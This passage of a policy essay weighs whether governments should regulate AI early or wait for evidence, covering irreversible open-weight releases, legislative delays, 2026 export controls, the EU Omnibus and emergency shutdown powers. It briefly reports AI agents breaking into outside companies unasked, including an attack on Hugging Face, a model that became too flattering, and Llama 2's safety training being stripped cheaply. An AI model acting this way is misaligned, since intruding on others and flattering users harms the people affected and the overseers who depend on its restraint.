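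Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day waiting period resembles a speed limit, but its length would not automatically depend on what evaluators found. An adaptive limit would shorten the wait after reassuring results and lengthen it after alarming ones. The theory does not determine how fast is safe, because that depends on the regulator's own estimate of the danger. It also assumes that the regulator can measure how far a developer has scaled up and enforce the cap, including inside the company.

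### How hard is it to take AI back?

Open-weight models are the clearest example of a release that nobody can reverse. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone posted the weights online. Later that year Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from the largest chat version of Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, for less than $200. Publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities therefore belongs in the top row of the table.

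A company can switch off a model it hosts, as Anthropic had to do with two of its own in June 2026. It is harder to know how much people will depend on such a model by the time someone wants to withdraw it.

Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting round internet blocks increased. This suggests that the programmers did depend on ChatGPT but adapted easily, partly because people evaded the ban. ChatGPT was then only four months old, so a similar block would probably be more disruptive now.

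Users can also become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many people objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days. An update that April had made the same model too flattering. Users' attachment delayed its removal from ChatGPT by about six months, to February 2026.

There is less direct evidence about firms. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 roughly shows what can happen when software they rely on suddenly fails. It disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, and one insurer estimated the direct loss to America's 500 largest companies at $5.4 billion. A planned withdrawal of an AI model should cost less, since customers could switch to a rival, but it would still cost something. In the two-period example, if withdrawing a harmful system caused society a loss of 20 in addition to the remaining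 harm, the bound of 800 would fall to 600.

### How hard is it to take rules back?

Some AI rules have been easy to remove. Kolt and colleagues compare how the United States, China and the EU can change theirs. President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI less than 15 months after it was issued. China called its 2023 rules on generative AI "interim", and the US standards agency describes its voluntary framework as a "living document". The EU's AI Act is harder to amend, but the European Commission can update some important provisions without a new law, and the EU has already postponed some of the Act's duties. Kolt and colleagues note that none of these mechanisms specifies what information would lead to a change. A government could therefore keep a rule that the evidence no longer supports, or drop one that the evidence still supports.

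The American drug law of 1962 is a well-studied example of a costly rule that requires evidence before a product goes on sale. Congress passed it after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Manufacturers already had to show that a new drug was safe, and the law also made them show that it worked. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman reported that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 42 a year in 1951–62 to about 16 a year in 1963–70. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their drug spending.

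Other economists questioned how much of this decline the law had caused, since the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and was falling in other countries too. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, where rules were looser. If American research productivity would have fallen as much as Britain's without the law, then the law roughly halved it, which is a large effect but much smaller than the raw decline suggests.

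The benefits are also in dispute. Peltzman inferred from sales that people had wasted little money on ineffective drugs before 1962. But when the government reviewed about 3,400 products approved before the law, it found that about 1,000 did not work for their claimed uses. The basic requirement is still in force more than 60 years later, although Congress and the Food and Drug Administration have since found ways to speed up approval. An AI approval system could be similarly hard to repeal, but it might also protect people from products that do not work.

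Relying on lawsuits instead of regulation can also reduce innovation. Gans cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended. Those who would delay regulation and rely on liability therefore have to take this effect into account.

Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, writes that in environmental policy, sunk costs and political inflexibility often matter more than irreversible damage. Nobody has made the same comparison for AI, and the examples here suggest that the answer depends on the decision. The case for acting early is strong for a duty to test a model before publishing its weights, because the duty is easy to drop later and publication is permanent. Requiring approval for every new version of a hosted chatbot is much harder to justify, because the company can withdraw a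 bad version and the approval system might last for decades.

Legislators can make a rule easier to reverse by giving it an expiry date. If an expiry date cut the chance that a needless restriction survives from 50% to 10%, the bound in the two-period example would fall from 126 to about 97, and starting small would be the better choice for more systems. But a rule people still need could lapse because legislators did not renew it in time.

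## Can governments act fast enough once the evidence exists?

A year's warning is of limited use to a government that needs two years to respond. Better research could shorten the part of that time spent gathering evidence. The rest depends on whether officials want to act and have the legal powers and staff to do so. Delays in recent AI policy have ranged from days to years.

| Decision | Starting point | Took effect | Time taken |
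|---|---|---|---|
| EU powers to enforce rules on general-purpose models | Proposal of the AI Act, 21 April 2021 | 2 August 2026 | 63 months |
| California's SB 53 | Veto of SB 1047, 29 September 2024 | 1 January 2026 | 15 months |
| EU law postponing parts of the AI Act | Proposal, 19 November 2025 | 27 July 2026 | 8 months |
| US export controls on two Anthropic models | Publication of their system card, 9 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 3 days |

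### Where the time went in Brussels and Sacramento

The European Union spent only about half of the 63 months negotiating. Parliament and the member states reached political agreement in December 2023, after almost 32 months. The member states gave their final approval in May 2024, and the Act entered into force on 1 August. The Act gave developers of general-purpose models a further year before their duties began, and the European Commission had to wait another year before it could fine them. Developers of models on sale by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

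Those last two years gave companies time to prepare and officials time to write a code of practice. Lawmakers had already decided what they wanted, so a lack of evidence does not explain this part of the delay. The 63-month figure overstates the delay for general-purpose models, which were not in the original proposal. Even so, enforcement began 44 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

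In California, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed it that summer. In his veto message, Governor Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. In a press release his office issued the same day, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, he asked experts for an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models.

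The experts took until June 2025 to report, more than half of the 15 months between the veto and SB 53's entry into force. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* drew mostly on existing research and the history of other industries. It probably helped more by giving Newsom a narrower proposal he could sign than by revealing new facts about the danger. Industry opposition was also an obstacle in 2024. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* (2025), an AP story in The Independent, says he sided with technology companies that found SB 1047 too rigid.

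In September 2026 Newsom revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), he asked state agencies how to require outside safety evaluators and a "kill switch", a way to shut a model down in an emergency. In a statement quoted in Business Today's *Panic button*, he said the stakes were "too high to wait or delay action".

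A defender of the veto can say that Newsom was right to change his mind when the evidence changed, since no AI agent had broken into an outside company unasked in 2024 and several had by September 2026. But the veto also meant that no outside audit was legally required before the attack on Hugging Face. SB 1047 would have required annual audits from January 2026, six months before the attack, and reports of certain safety incidents within 72 hours. Nobody knows whether an auditor would have noticed the weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment.

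### Export controls, an accord and an investigation

The fastest response of 2026 came from the US Commerce Department, which used export-control law on 12 June to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its newest models. In practice, the company had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that expressly rejected mandatory licensing of AI models, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*.

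The department eased the controls on 26 June and lifted them on 30 June. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and to tell the government about malicious use. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*, the company also promised officials access to models before release and added filters that temporarily diverted some ordinary programming requests to an older model. The government therefore obtained a degree of early access in 18 days that SB 53 does not give California.

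The order's reasons and legal basis were less impressive. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that officials seemed to have been surprised, relied on potentially questionable powers designed for other purposes, and gave Anthropic no due process. He adds that whether the order was wise depends on whom one believes about the vulnerability that prompted it. A public finding would have let outsiders judge this and helped other developers check their own models for the same weakness. The White House also got OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6 just by asking. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

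*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, less accountable and less stable than a statute. Officials imposed the June controls, for example, in days and lifted them after private negotiations, leaving mostly company promises.

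The White House accord of 29 September is weaker still, because a company that breached it might suffer bad publicity but could not be taken to court for the breach. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, which provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. In late November Tam still counted it among the administration's voluntary safeguards.

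The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection and competition law, can demand documents and sue over unfair or deceptive conduct. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The FTC usually keeps its investigations confidential until it settles or sues, so in December outsiders had little way of knowing how far this one had got.

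Ramzanali and Lenhart call the reliance on laws written for other purposes "regulatory debt", comparing it to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline and have to fix later. Their history of privacy law suggests that a lack of evidence is often not what holds Congress back. In 1973 a federal advisory committee recommended that people should be able to see and correct records about themselves, and that organisations should use data only for the purpose for which they collected it. Congress applied these principles to federal agencies the following year, but not to private companies. Although the general problem was already well understood, it later protected particular kinds of record one at a time. It protected video rentals 15 years after the committee's recommendations, when a reporter had obtained a Supreme Court nominee's rental history.

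### The same incidents, opposite conclusions

By mid-September 2026, California and the federal government had the same public evidence about the summer's incidents. Governor Newsom ordered new proposals. President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that AI legislation could not be rushed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The two governments may have weighed competition with China differently, and Newsom was also a likely presidential candidate.

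Public opinion does not explain the federal position. The podcast host Rob Wiblin cites polls in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development. He also cites figures in which 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly.

California's experts delivered their recommendations on 18 November, two months after Newsom's order. They want the state to set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Under their proposals, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 48 hours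 instead of 15 days, and an imminent catastrophe within 24 hours, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*.

In early December these were still recommendations. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, says he will work with the legislature to turn them into law. A California law passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, more than 17 months after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. Legislators can make a law effective immediately if two-thirds of each house vote for it as an urgent measure, so how long Californians wait will depend more on the size of the majority than on further research.

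Even the preliminary steps have been slow in Congress. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft law. They split it up because a single bill would have had to go through as many as eight committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The rules for frontier models became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December.

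By 1 December, Trahan was instead rewriting the bill, perhaps without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would expand incident reporting, require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, and override only state laws that were less strict. For three years, the June draft would have overridden any state law specifically regulating AI model development, so it would probably have blocked much of what California now proposes. Any version Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

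The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member votes, overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to join them. Several Republican senators support AI legislation, but perhaps not a bill strict enough to slow the leading companies. If most of Congress wanted such a bill and the president vetoed it, stronger evidence would help only if it persuaded the president or about a quarter of the Senate's Republicans.

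### Rules designed to change

Legislatures can save time later by letting officials adjust the details of a law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The Commission can change this figure through a delegated act, which updates technical parts of a law without new legislation. Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, and can extend this period by another three. The process may therefore take well under a year, compared with more than three years for the original Act.

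The threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, a developer could match a model that once took 10²⁵ operations to train with about 1.1 × 10²⁴, and the presumption would not apply. The Commission can designate a less heavily trained model individually, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel. But a delegated act cannot create a new kind of duty, so it would not be enough if lawmakers had overlooked a danger altogether.

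A review clause requires someone to reexamine a rule by a set date. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend updates every year (California Governor's Office, 2025). The first recommendations are due by January 2027. After the summer's incidents, Governor Newsom convened his own experts rather than wait for them. An annual review may suit gradual changes in technology, but it is likely to be too slow after an emergency.

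Planned reviews also have a poor record. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen surveyed American environmental, health and safety rules and found few programmes that both planned to revise their rules as knowledge improved and took steps to produce that knowledge. Agencies have little spare time to reopen settled disputes, and companies that have paid to meet one standard may resist a new one.

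Governments can act late even when the law sets a deadline. Since 1977, US law has required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on common air pollutants every five years, with the first reviews due by the end of 1980. The agency issued its revised limits for airborne particles in 1987, almost seven years late. It finished the next revision in 1997, under a court order that the American Lung Association had won. The deadline still helped, because without it the association would have had a much weaker case.

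Sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date, put more pressure on legislators. In the June draft, for example, the override of state laws would end after three years, and the states would recover their powers if Congress could not agree on what should follow. But three years is a long time in AI. At the doubling rates the UN panel cites, the software tasks that AI can complete would become 35 to 512 times as long over that period.

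Regulators can also learn before they write detailed rules by using a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a company tests a product under an agreed plan. Britain's financial regulator opened an early one in 2016. The AI Act requires EU countries to provide sandboxes for AI. Companies that follow the plan in good faith are not fined under the Act but remain liable for harm to others. A sandbox can work well for a tool that reads medical scans in one hospital, because officials can watch what happens to the patients. It is much less informative about a frontier model with millions of uses, and it offers no protection if the model escapes from the trial.

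### The EU Omnibus

A law that officials can easily revise is also easy to weaken. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The National Law Review reports that the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and on 2 August 2028 for another, which covers AI in products such as medical devices. The duties for the first group would have begun on 2 August 2026, six days after the Omnibus took effect.

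Nobody had yet seen whether the duties prevented harm or cost too much, because companies had never had to comply with them. The Commission's main argument was that the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready. That was a fair reason for some delay, because companies would have had to guess what inspectors wanted, and a wrong guess would have hurt small firms most. The Commission originally proposed that the duties should begin once the standards and other support were available, and by the two new dates at the latest. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for, but the duties will not start sooner if the standards are ready early.

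The same law tightened other rules, including by banning AI systems for making sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. Public anger had grown in January 2026, after users of xAI's Grok chatbot produced large numbers of such images. The ban therefore takes effect about 11 months after the harm became widely visible. The victims were identifiable and hardly anyone defended the practice. Lawmakers may find it much harder to move that quickly against a less visible danger with a profitable industry behind it.

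The Omnibus also makes the difference in durability between executive action and legislation look smaller. American officials lifted the June export controls within weeks, and the EU changed its high-risk rules before they had applied. But the EU had to publish a proposal and debate it for eight months, so opponents could see the reasons and argue against them.

### Emergency powers granted in advance

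The most direct way to shorten the delay is to decide beforehand who may stop a dangerous model and on what grounds. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain the technical means to shut their systems down, and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. Because the secretary could use that power only after such an incident, it might limit further damage but could not prevent the initial harm.

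The European Commission has had a power of this kind since August 2026. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine one that refuses. The EU's 63-month legislative effort was very slow, but one benefit is that it now has a public legal procedure for a case like that of Fable 5, where American officials had to improvise.

The wording of the trigger affects how officials weigh the two kinds of error. Suppose that an 18-day shutdown costs $100 million a day, or $1.8 billion in total, and would prevent an attack causing $100 billion of damage. The shutdown would be worth the cost if the chance of the attack were above 1.8%. Officials who had to show that a catastrophe was "imminent" might feel unable to act until the chance was far higher. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that critics raised a similar objection to a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared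 privately with lawmakers in November. The critics doubted that the government would ever use its power to block a model, because the bill's threshold was so high. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the draft.

A low bar for intervention makes abuse and harmful mistakes more likely, so the law needs some check on officials. Under California's proposal, the developer would have to try to contain the problem first, and the state would step in only if the danger was grave and the developer could not or would not act. A shutdown order would stay in force during an appeal. This would prevent the developer from using the courts to delay a shutdown, but it could leave a mistaken order in place for months. The law could instead make orders expire after a short period unless a judge extends them. American federal courts already issue temporary restraining orders that normally last at most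 14 days if the other side has had no chance to respond.

Governments need people who can tell when to use their legal authority. Bullock argues that the federal government must start building this expertise now, because it can't be built in days or months. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and let it write detailed rules for auditors. He contrasts the draft with Illinois's audit law, which gives no agency explicit power to write such rules and lets developers choose and pay their auditors. Auditors may then compete to be the least demanding. He writes that California's law has a similar weakness, because xAI can comply by publishing a safety framework that describes its practices only in general terms.

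California's experts acknowledge that it is difficult to disable models already running on independent servers. For open-weight models, the government would therefore have to use its emergency power before release, when it has the least evidence from real use.

### Is there enough time?

Wiblin expects AI to transform the world within a few years and still thinks policy can help. He points out that Congress can add AI measures to bills that a president is reluctant to veto, such as the annual defence bill, and that the Senate can block nominees. Committees can make company staff testify under oath, for example about what their models are doing and which safety tests they have not published. Hearings need neither a new law nor the president's consent, so they could produce evidence within weeks of the new Congress taking office in January 2027.

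Legislators can also work faster than their reputation suggests. In the seven weeks between the June draft and the FRONTIER Act, the drafters cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Newsom's experts needed only two months. A legislature with a good draft ready can pass it quickly when public opinion suddenly changes.

The pessimistic view is that governments make laws too slowly. Wiblin himself cites growing evidence that companies could fully automate AI research as early as 2027. If that happened at the end of the year, an ordinary California law passed in 2027 would take effect at about the same time. A federal law would need a president willing to sign it or a two-thirds vote in both houses, and agencies often take another year or more to write detailed rules. Governments would have to rely mostly on powers they already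 held. Once AI systems did the research, the next generation of models might also arrive before officials had finished assessing the last.

Wiblin thinks workarounds such as hearings will not be enough on that timetable. He wants California to act as a stopgap. He expects it will take another shock, at least as alarming as the Hugging Face attack, to change the president's mind or produce a majority that can override him. He therefore wants people to draft strong laws now, while they have time to think.

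This plan depends on the next shock being survivable and on lawmakers choosing well while the public is frightened. The USA PATRIOT Act illustrates the risk in the second condition. Congress passed it 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and parts of it came from proposals that officials had wanted for years. Legislators worried about some of the new surveillance powers, so they set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Drafting early can prevent careless mistakes, but it may also help the drafters get a law passed that would have failed in calmer times.

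This disagreement depends largely on how much time governments have. If humans still do most AI research in 2030, even a law that takes as long to pass as the AI Act could arrive in time to be useful, and legislators could correct it as they learned more. If companies automate the research in 2027, the most useful preparations are those governments can finish within months, such as hiring evaluators, drafting emergency orders and rehearsing a shutdown with the companies. Governments would lose fairly little by making these preparations if the faster forecast turned out to be wrong.
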